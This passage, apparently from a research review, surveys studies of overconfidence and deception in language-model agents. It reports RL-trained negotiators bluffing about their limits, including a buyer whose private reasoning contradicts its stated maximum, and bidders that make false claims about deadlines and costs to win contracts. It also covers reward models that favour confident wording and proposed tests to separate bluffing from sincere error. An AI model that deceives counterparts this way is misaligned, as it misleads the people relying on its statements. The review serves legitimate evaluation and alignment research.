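The opening offers explain much of this. In the rice negotiations, the seller's limit could be from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. Suppose the true limits are $1.65 and $2.55. If both agents know this, a buyer that matches the study's average opens at about $1.76, which leaves the seller a small profit. A buyer that knows only the range opens at about $1.39, which is too low for the seller to accept. The uninformed buyer then makes larger concessions, but its last offer is still about 11 cents lower than the informed buyer's.

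Uninformed buyers made opening offers beyond the seller's true limit in 66% of negotiations, and uninformed sellers made opening offers beyond the buyer's in 71%. When both agents knew the limits, this happened only 5 to 7% of the time. Informed agents also bargained less hard against an uninformed rival than against an informed one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a deal was possible made the informed agents more willing to settle.

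They compare the advantage of ignorance with Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. An agent rarely makes a demand it knows is impossible, but it can make one in good faith if it doesn't know. The informed rival knows the other agent is ignorant, and ends up accepting a worse price. But this ignorance only partly resembles commitment, because the uninformed agent is free to retreat, and does so by a long way. Its opening offer works more like an anchor, pulling the final price towards it.

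This advantage doesn't require overconfidence. A buyer that opens near the bottom of the range may be judging the seller's likely limit correctly, and a rejected opening uses up only one of six rounds. Aggressive offers can therefore have some of the benefits that a false belief has in bargaining models. Persuasive language wasn't essential either. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, but the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

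Qwen3-8B, the model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues later trained, didn't show the effect. Its sellers did better than its buyers in all four versions of the game, and got about 61% of the gain even when the buyer was the uninformed side. One of its negotiations suggests a reason. The buyer opened by offering $6.17 for a bag of salt, the most it could pay. If an agent opens at its own limit, not knowing its rival's limit can't have made its opening offer tougher. The researchers say only that the effect may depend on a model's ability and on how they set the price ranges.

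### Training buyers and sellers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent's reward was its share of the gain from trade, or zero if the talks failed, and did not depend on honesty. Some runs trained only the buyer, against a fixed seller, and others trained only the seller. In a third set, one model learned both roles by playing against itself.

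A judge model scored each agent's honesty about its own limit from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at its own expense. Informed agents from the five untrained models in the table scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without quite lying. Some did lie, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread but said it couldn't go below $2.30. Each agent's instructions state its limit, so a false claim about it is a bluff rather than a mistake.

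Training only one side made that side a harder and less honest bargainer. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty fell by about 0.35 points. Trained sellers moved it by 35% with one algorithm and 47% with the other, and their honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points respectively. With the second algorithm, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. These sellers made extreme demands but were not necessarily overconfident, since they had learned from experience that this buyer would often overpay.

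The way the researchers turned earnings into rewards strengthened some of these effects. They ran 16 attempts at each negotiation and rewarded each attempt by its rank instead of the amount it earned. A failed attempt therefore ranked below every profitable one, no matter how much the agent could have gained from a deal. When they rewarded the amount, the buyer's honesty fell by half as much with one algorithm and by about as much as before with the other.

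After self-play, the model that had learned both roles bargained harder as a seller than as a buyer, so prices favoured the seller instead of settling at a fair compromise, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The study's main text reports a resulting loss of up to 0.14 of the available gain, but according to its appendix, that figure comes from games in which the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. When the jointly trained model played both sides, the loss was about 0.08 in the version where neither agent knew the other's limit.

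These losses don't show that the seller had misjudged its chances. When the model played both sides and only the buyer was informed, one algorithm led the seller to bargain harder, which raised its average earnings by 0.15 and lowered the buyer's by 0.22, counting failed talks as zero. Self-play rewards each role only for its own share, so it can favour a strategy that lowers the two sides' combined earnings.

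The results are good evidence that rewarding profit can teach a model to bluff, at least a small model that doesn't reason in writing. They leave the sincere-error hypothesis open, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored honesty but not calibration. The researchers could have measured calibration by privately asking the agents, before and after training, how likely each offer was to produce a deal.

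*EpiAgent* does include a test of beliefs in bargaining, where its agents guess each other's private negotiating style. After training, the researchers replaced these guesses with random ones or with the truth:

| Guess about the rival's style | Average reward in one role | Average reward in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The agent's own | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| True | 0.20 | 0.51 |

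Agents did better in this game with accurate beliefs than with random guesses. But random guesses can be wrong in any direction, whereas overconfident agents consistently overestimate their chances. A closer test would always tell the agent that its rival gives way easily, and check whether it earns more than when it is told the truth.

### Whether deadlock taught restraint

In the contest models, overconfidence stops being an advantage when fighting does enough harm to the contestants. Failed talks could have a similar effect in training.

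Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tracked this process over 60 rounds of training. A buyer, played by the model Qwen3-30B, bargained over Amazon products with a seller played by an unchanging copy of the same model. The buyer earned 1 point if it got the seller down to cost, nothing if it paid its whole budget, and nothing if the talks failed. Its strategy went through four phases:

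- In rounds 0 to 12, its opening offers fell steeply from close to its budget, and it captured more of the gain.
- In rounds 12 to 20, its openings were so low that the seller often refused to deal. Talks dragged on, and the average reward stopped rising.
- In rounds 20 to 30, it opened slightly higher, and deals recovered.
- In rounds 30 to 60, its openings fell again and talks grew longer, but about 90% of them still ended in a deal.

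Deadlock therefore made the buyer more restrained, but only for a while. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. In one of their examples, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid the full $56. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said, "I can go no higher." In its private reasoning on the same turn, it had noted that even $35 was within its budget. The seller believed the claim and accepted $30. The buyer was knowingly bluffing, and its view of its own position was accurate.

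The reward gave the buyer little reason to hold back. By the end of training, it was getting 84% of the gain when it reached a deal. Even if the seller would always have agreed to an even split, holding out for 84% earns the buyer more on average as long as at least 60% of talks succeed, and 92% succeeded in tests on new products.

A direct penalty worked much faster than deadlock. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the talks ended and it lost a point. Before training, the buyer did this in about 10% of negotiations, but it almost stopped within the first few rounds of training. A similar penalty for failed talks might have produced more lasting restraint. Researchers could test the contest models' prediction by varying that penalty and checking whether opening offers become more moderate as it rises.

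The trained buyer had also adapted to one seller. When it faced GPT-5.4 instead, it reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 played the buyer. But its average reward was 0.41, more than twice GPT-5.4's 0.18 as buyer. Its bolder offers more than made up for the lost deals, so its higher failure rate was not a sign of overconfidence in this case. If the seller had been learning too, it might have begun to refuse those offers.

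Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less bold. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two small Qwen models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but they reached fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, the models closed more deals again but lost some of the increase in their share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and mistakenly accepting a loss.

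Training an agent to win at bargaining doesn't always make it bolder. Different starting points may help explain why the two experiments had opposite results. Liu and Chen's buyer began by offering almost its whole budget, so it could gain a lot by bargaining harder. Bergemann's models had already learned to hold out and were losing deals. The two experiments also used different rewards.

An agent can also open boldly without losing deals if it concedes at the right time. Before the training experiments, Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five existing models. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the others and got the largest share of the gain and the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, and it got the smallest share and the fewest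 deals. An evaluator that saw only o3's opening demands might have called it overconfident.

Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent partly because two agents that learn together can settle into a bad pattern. The self-play runs by Miceli-Barone and colleagues show that this can happen.

### Bidders that rewrite their own strategy

An agent can also adapt without any change to its underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two bidders competed for a client's contract in 50 scenarios, and one of them could revise its written strategy after seeing how it had done. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities and costs. In one scenario, a shop owner wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. The bidders were a junior developer who needed 21 days and a senior developer who charged at least $6,500, and either could look like the ideal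 candidate by lying.

GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. It also served as an auditor that compared their statements with their profiles. These are the results for six models when their instructions didn't mention deception:

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Sessions with a false claim before | Sessions with a false claim after | Turns with a false claim before | Turns with a false claim after |
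|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% | 54% | 70% |

The bidders made false claims in most sessions before revising anything, so competition and a trusting client were enough to produce deception. After one revision, they made false claims in more of their turns and won far more often.

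A change in test format may explain part of the rise in wins. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single pitch. In that test, the two bidders' win rates added up to at most 16%, so the client seems to have rejected both most of the time. When bidders debated over several turns, the two rates always added up to 100%. Ying and colleagues say the revised strategies came from sessions with several turns. If they also tested those strategies in such sessions, the win rate could have risen even if the strategies were no better.

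It is also unclear how much the lying helped. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told some bidders to improve without lying, and these bidders also won often, with Gemini winning every contract. But the auditor found more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with just under four when bidders revised their strategies freely. No group was honest enough to show how well a truthful bidder would do.

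### Whether the bidders knew they were lying

Ying and colleagues also asked bidders whether their own statements had been deceptive, and compared the answers with the auditor's findings. This test covered three models in ten scenarios, with instructions that allowed deception. Bidders that had freely revised their strategies recognised all their deceptive statements. They had often planned the deception in their written reflections, where Gemini explicitly chose it in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

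This suggests that the bidders know they are bluffing. The junior developer promises 14 days while its profile still lists 21, and reflection changes only the bidder's instructions, so the model can compare the two figures as well as it could before. In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning changed the prosecutors themselves, and they became worse at recognising invented evidence.

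Bidders recognised fewer of their deceptive statements when the researchers steered them towards deception by telling them that ethics came second to victory. Gemini then recognised only 67% and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but the bidders may just have stopped calling their claims deceptive. Kimi, for example, admitted giving misleading information but described it as bluffing, a normal part of bargaining. Asking bidders how many days the job would really take would test for self-deception more directly. A bidder that privately answered "21" would still hold an accurate belief, whatever it called its promise to the client.

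Even that question would test honesty about a known fact rather than confidence, because the profiles state each bidder's abilities. To test for overconfidence, researchers could give a bidder a record of its past jobs, some late and some on time, and have it estimate its chance of meeting the deadline both privately and in its bid.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once almost everyone uses it. Their experiment could not show this, because only one bidder revised its strategy, and only once, and the client never found out whether the winner kept its promises. Early success may not last. In Gannon and Zhang's model, highly confident agents do well at first but lose their advantage as they spread. To test stability, researchers could let bidders and clients adapt over many rounds, then introduce an honest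 bidder into a population of deceivers and check whether it wins more contracts than they do.

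## Overconfidence that arises without an opponent, and rewards that reduce it

Language models also become overconfident in training without an opponent, so competition may not be the cause of a debater's or negotiator's overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words were about right after its first training on text, but clearly less accurate after developers had trained it to follow instructions and please users. In this later training, rewarding answers that people prefer can raise confidence, and so can rewarding correct answers.

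### Paying for answers that people prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people will prefer. It scores each response, and a larger gap between two scores means a more certain prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If the reward model scores some habit too highly, the language model will learn it.

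Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether confidence is one of these habits. They added a random confidence rating to the end of each response in a benchmark and had reward models score the results. The reward models consistently scored the same response higher with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 out of 10 than with one of 0 to 3, even when the benchmark marked the response as bad. The datasets used to train reward models rarely contain such ratings, so the models probably learned to favor confident wording and generalized from that to numbers.

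Models trained on these scores gave ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, but their calibration did not always get worse. For Llama3-8B, ordinary preference training reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. On one set of school mathematics problems, the error fell from 44 points to 26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Accuracy and error add up to about 100% both before and after, so the model was nearly certain of every answer throughout, and the error shrank only because the model got more answers right.

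Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which some training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias acted directly on the ratings. In nine of the twelve comparisons, calibration error was higher than after ordinary preference training. This is better evidence that the reward itself inflates confidence.

One remedy was to retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones. Another was to score each response without its rating, then reward confidence if the score was above the recent average and penalise it if the score was below. Llama's calibration error on a set of common-sense questions fell from 17 points to 12 with the first remedy and to 5 with the second. But the second remedy doesn't give the highest reward for stating the true probability. Its bonus is proportional to the rating, so the rating that earns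 the most reward is always either the highest or the lowest.

### Whether this is already a contest

Preference training could count as competitive, since a response scores highly when an audience is likely to prefer it to other responses. El and Zou trained their sales writers in much the same way. But the model has no rival that might back down, and no one answers its claims. Preference training could therefore teach a model to sound certain because certainty persuades, though it gives the model no practice at deterring anyone.

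Overconfidence learned from a reward model is strategic in a broad sense if human raters take confidence as a sign of knowledge. But if the reward model merely extended their preference for confidence to cases they never judged, the language model is exploiting a measurement error. The experiments with added ratings can't show which of these happened, because they tested reward models and not people.

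Researchers could separate the effect of pleasing an audience from the effect of competing for it by training one model on raters' choices between two responses and another on the same raters' scores for single responses. Radzevick and Moore's results with human advisers suggest that the first model would become more overconfident.

### Paying only for correct answers

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score answers the same way, so developers who want high scores have little reason to teach a model to abstain.

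Confidence rises sharply under this reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 88% to above 98% during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model of similar size on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error on those questions fell from 53 points to 37 because it answered many more of them correctly. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed and the error rose from 40 points to 46. The figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100% on both kinds of question.

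A larger model showed the same pattern. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and then tested it on difficult science questions. After training that rewarded only correctness, the model was almost completely certain of every answer. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 54% to 60%, but its calibration error rose from 25 points to 40.

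The incentive to guess doesn't fully explain this. A model could guess and honestly report a 20% chance of being right, because the reward ignores the report. One possible cause is that assured reasoning leads to correct answers slightly more often than hesitant reasoning, so training reinforces the assured style, which then appears in wrong answers too. Whatever the cause, grading against an answer key gives no reward for impressing a judge or intimidating an opponent. Overconfidence that arises under such grading is therefore the best evidence for the ordinary-training hypothesis, though competition could still add to the effect.

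Ordinary training may also make a model favour its own side. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A model with this bias would overrate its own debate speeches even if it had never trained against an opponent.

### How far people rely on confident answers

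People often act on a model's confident answers even when those answers are wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Across languages, answers with strong phrases such as "I am 100% sure" were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama models were no more accurate when they used strong phrases than when they used weaker ones.

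Bilingual participants then saw difficult geography questions and only the opening words of a model's reply to each, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves, and they relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time.

| Language | Strong answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | Strong answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B | Strong replies that people relied on | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, GPT-4o | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B |
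|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 38% | 66% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 16% | 63% | 55% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 15% | 77% | 62% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 15% | 70% | 79% | 12% | 55% |

The last two columns show the error rate multiplied by the reliance rate. They are rough estimates, because the two rates come from different questions, and people who saw a whole answer might notice some mistakes.

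More hedging would not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, apparently because they discounted the hedges. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. A model could therefore gain trust by leaving out hedges, without claiming to be certain.

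### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the correctness reward so that confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and it earns

C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

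This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores −0.6 on average if the model reports 100% confidence and 0.04 if it reports 20%. Guessing still scores slightly higher than refusing, which scores 0, but the model now does better by reporting its low confidence.

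Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers rewarded only calibration, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average. Even with both parts, some other proper scoring rules would still favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

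This method, called RLCR, cut calibration error on the training task to 3 points, compared with 37 for correctness-only training, while accuracy fell by about 1 point. On new tasks, the error was 21 points instead of 46. Changing the reward helped more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty, which reduced the correctness-only model's error only from 37 points to 34.

Damani and colleagues also had the model answer each question several times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Since at most one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on the training task but often exceeded 100% on new tasks. The same kind of check revealed overconfidence in the two-copy debates.

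*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later method, trains directly on the probabilities that a model gives to each possible confidence report from 0 to 100, instead of sampling one report and rewarding it. Average calibration error over five sets of questions fell from 28 points to 11 for a Llama model, from 44 to 19 for Ministral and from 38 to 29 for Qwen. Qwen hardly improved on school mathematics, which was not part of the training.

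CALIBER asks the model for its confidence twice. Before it starts reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. These are the calibration errors of the 30-billion-parameter model, in points, based on the second estimate:

| Questions | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
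|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 14 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Difficult science | 25 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| General trivia | 30 | 42 | 14 | 11 |
| Obscure facts | 89 | 94 | 44 | 40 |

The model answered only about 5% of the obscure-fact questions correctly, so even after CALIBER it was far too confident about them. RLCR reduced accuracy on the science questions to 43%, compared with 60% for correctness-only training and 58% for CALIBER. The estimate made before reasoning is closer to what an agent needs when deciding whether to enter a contest, but Finlay and colleagues report calibration error only for the one made afterward.

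One method in the same comparison had an error of only 2 points on mathematics, but its confidence reports were uninformative because they were nearly the same for every answer. A correct answer got a higher rating than a wrong one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three of these methods, including RLCR, reduced calibration error but made models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It helped to first fine-tune the models to use a wider range of confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that trained models tend to reuse a few values for both right and wrong answers.

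Calibration training may partly work by bringing out knowledge that a model already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after such training, a model reported low confidence in most of the errors it still made, and that the signal behind these reports was already present in the pretrained model. If so, some overconfidence arises when a model turns an internal estimate into words, and is neither a bluff nor a sincere error of the usual kind. But the signal is not always easy to find. Damani and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of their correctness-only model, and it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on the training task.

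### What agents with a shared goal gain from exchanging confidence

Agents working toward the same correct answer have no reason to exaggerate their confidence to each other. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The models answered a question, exchanged reasons and revised their answers. In some runs they also exchanged confidence scores, and the system chose the more confident model's final answer.

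On a broad knowledge test, sharing calibrated scores raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Llama from 78% to 83%. Part of this gain may come from how the system settled disagreements, since without scores it picked one of the two answers at random. But Llama's own final answers also improved, from 77% to 83%, so the exchange itself seems to have helped.

Calibrating the scores made a difference only in some cases. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 used scores based on the probabilities of their answer words, calibration raised accuracy on the knowledge test from 80% to almost 84%. In disagreements after one round of discussion where their scores differed, the correct model was the more confident one 57% of the time with calibration, compared with 27% without it. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the same pair scored 78% with or without calibration. Calibration also changed almost nothing on the knowledge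 test when GPT-4o-mini and Llama stated their confidence instead. Sharing confidence did not always beat working alone. On one set of mathematics problems, Phi-4 did better by itself than in any of the discussions.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that combined correctness with the accuracy of their stated confidence. Five copies of a model discussed each question. Most gains over a majority vote without discussion were 2 points or less, though Llama-3.1-8B gained 6 points on difficult science questions. The researchers prove that confidence-weighted discussion moves a group towards the right answer on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

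That condition can fail. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, collected 18 models' answers to difficult programming tasks. When one model was right and another wrong, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time, so a coordinator that trusted it would have done worse than one that chose between the two at random. Armstrong's method corrects each model's confidence using its record. If a model's answers at 90% confidence have been right 60% of the time, the method multiplies its next 90% by about two-thirds. This raised the share of tasks for which the coordinator chose a correct program from 14% to 28%. On an easier set of tasks, the share rose from 88% to 92%, and on a third set the result was inconclusive.

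The correction needs results from every model. When the coordinator was told only whether the model it chose was right, calibration error on the difficult programming tasks rose by 30 points or more. The models in this experiment also received no reward for being chosen. If being chosen earned them a fee, they might exaggerate as Arghal and colleagues' agent did.

### Whether calibration would survive competition

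None of these studies then trained its calibrated models to win contests, so they don't show whether the improvement would survive that training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration rewards apply to single answers and not to an agent's eventual success at a long task. Success in a contest is even harder to predict because it also depends on the opponent.

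Further training can damage calibration even without competition. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning models on new tasks generally made their stated confidence less accurate, and a method designed to limit such side effects reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. If a calibrated model became overconfident after learning to debate, the cause might be the extra training rather than the debates. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a model given the same amount of training on tasks without an opponent.

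Retaining the calibration reward during competitive training might keep an agent's private reports accurate without making its public claims honest. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly when asked, but they kept using misleading tactics in court. If developers instead scored the same report for both accuracy and persuasiveness, then according to the earlier formula, the agent would still inflate it.

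## Evaluations that could detect strategic overconfidence

To tell a bluff from a sincere error, researchers need to measure how confident an agent is, how confident it says it is, and how confidently it acts, then compare all three with how often it wins. None of the training experiments described so far did this. Most of the tools exist, but each can give misleading results when used alone.

### Three measurements of one agent

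Researchers could test an agent trained by competition by matching it against opponents it beats half the time, so that accurate forecasts of its chance of winning would average 50%. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did something similar without opponents in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offering models programming contracts that they had a 50% chance of being able to complete.

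The researchers then take three measurements:

- For held confidence, they ask the agent for its chance of winning if both sides compete. They ask in a separate conversation that no opponent or judge sees, and score the answer with a proper scoring rule.
- For expressed confidence, they show the agent's messages to readers who know nothing else about the contest and ask what chance of winning the agent is claiming. An agent can sound certain without giving a number.
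- For acted-on confidence, they offer the agent contests that pay $100 for a win and cost a varying amount for a loss. The opponent cannot withdraw, because otherwise entering could pay even for an agent that expected to lose the fight.

An agent with a 50% chance of winning breaks even if a loss costs $100, and one with a 75% chance breaks even at $300. The largest loss an agent will risk therefore indicates the probability it acts on, provided it cares only about money. Three hypothetical agents, each with a true win rate of 50%, might produce these results:

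| Agent | Private forecast | Claim in messages | Largest loss it will risk | Probability its bets imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 52% | 80% | $108 | 52% |
| Sincerely overconfident | 75% | 78% | $300 | 75% |
| Accurate but aggressive | 51% | 55% | $200 | 67% |

The first two agents send almost the same messages but differ in their private forecasts and bets. The third agent's bets suggest that it is overconfident, but its forecast is too low to justify them. When it risks $200 at a forecast 51% chance of winning, its expected loss is $47.

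Researchers could find out why by offering it the same stakes on a random draw with a stated 50% chance of winning. An agent that also accepts the draw either likes risk or doesn't understand the odds. One that refuses the draw but enters the contest apparently values winning for its own sake.

These measurements can't show whether competition caused a sincere error. Barkan and colleagues found the second agent's pattern in models that faced no opponent. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly in line with their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

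### Whether forecasts and bets measure belief

If an agent cares only about its score, its private forecasts and bets should agree. Under the quadratic rule, forecasting a 75% chance of winning is like buying one ticket at every price up to 75 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if the agent wins. The agent forfeits what it paid if it loses, and misses the profit on tickets priced between 75 cents and $1 if it wins. In either case, adding up these amounts over all the tickets and doubling the total gives the quadratic penalty, which is 0.75² = 0.5625 after a loss and 0.25² = 0.0625 after a win.

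*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relationship to compare models' reported beliefs with the beliefs implied by a series of decisions. As the required probability rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash switched from yes to no at a single point in at least 95% of cases. The gap between implied and reported beliefs was smaller for these two models than for Llama 4 and a version of Qwen 3.6 that did not reason before answering.

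In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as an estimate based on all the remaining responses. Forecasts and bets therefore normally agree in capable models, so a gap between them that opened during competitive training would be informative.

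Weaker models often demanded better odds when Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a bet. A low stake from such a model may therefore reflect caution about betting rather than low confidence. Stakes can still track accuracy, even when the money is fictional. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked imaginary coins on their predictions, and predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time.

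Risk aversion can also hide overconfidence. After seeing the results of its earlier contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the share it accepted to about half, which was the right rate, but it still predicted success too often. Barkan and colleagues attribute the lower acceptance rate to high risk aversion. A test of its choices alone would have missed the overconfidence. The random draw also helps detect risk aversion, because a risk-averse agent would refuse a fair draw too.

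An agent's choices can reveal information that its forecasts leave out. Suppose it gives itself a 75% chance of winning each of 100 contests and chooses to enter 50. It wins 35 of those, but when researchers make it play the other 50, it wins only 15. The agent could evidently tell which contests it was more likely to win, although it gave the same forecast for all of them.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to medical diagnoses. All four models' decisions contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities lacked. For three of them, adding the decision reduced prediction error by only about 5% or 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues asked for forecasts and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other, which is hard to do with people.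 They warn that a sophisticated agent could still deliberately misreport and pass the test.

Telling a model how its forecasts will be scored may not change them much. When Yamin and colleagues told four models that their score would depend on squared error, three changed their forecasts about as much as they did when asked the same question twice. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or they may have ignored the scoring rule. Rewarding a model according to the rule could have a different effect from mentioning it in a prompt.

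A model's reported confidence also depends on how and when it is asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models how confident they were in fixed answers to trivia questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted their reported confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. DeepSeek Flash got 91% of the questions right and was well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with the answer. When the researchers asked afterwards, its average confidence in the same answers was only 78%.

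Researchers should therefore ask every agent the same questions, in several wordings and at the same stage of the contest. Most benchmarks use only one prompt, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). The stage matters because confidence can rise or fall during a task. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through Barkan's software tasks, while the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on other software tasks became less confident.

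Evaluations need to check models' predictions against real results, because models can agree with each other and still be wrong. For 87% of tasks, Kaddour's three models agreed before starting work on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

A single accuracy score can also mislead. An agent that always forecasts a 75% chance of winning even contests has an average quadratic penalty of 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for one that always forecasts 50%. But the penalty can also rise because an agent has become worse at telling which contests it will win, without becoming overconfident. Researchers should report the average forecast minus the win rate alongside the penalty.

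### Separating belief from statement

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues score lies told under pressure separately from errors in a model's neutral answers. Confidence can be scored the same way. The claim minus the private forecast measures bluffing, and the private forecast minus the win rate measures sincere error. In the table, the bluffer scores 28 points for bluffing and 2 for sincere error, while the sincerely overconfident agent scores 3 for bluffing and 25 for sincere error.

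MASK asks a model each neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the benchmark records no belief and doesn't count the model's statement as a lie. Another model interprets the answers, and its interpretations matched human labels in 86% of a sample. As a further check, Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's results 84% of the time.

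Adapting MASK to test confidence would require some changes. Repeated answers of 60%, 65% and 70% don't contradict each other the way yes and no do, so researchers should record the average and the spread. MASK also avoids prompts that supply new evidence, because evidence might change the model's belief. Every speech in a debate supplies evidence, so researchers have to ask the private question at the point where the agent makes its public claim. They can copy the conversation there and ask the question in the copy while the original continues.

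Asking a fresh copy of the model for its forecast could miss an error that arose during the contest. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities. About half the variation in the answers depended on the preceding reasoning. An agent's reasoning during a debate might therefore lead it to a 75% forecast, while a copy that had not taken part would still forecast 50%.

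### What the sum of two forecasts misses

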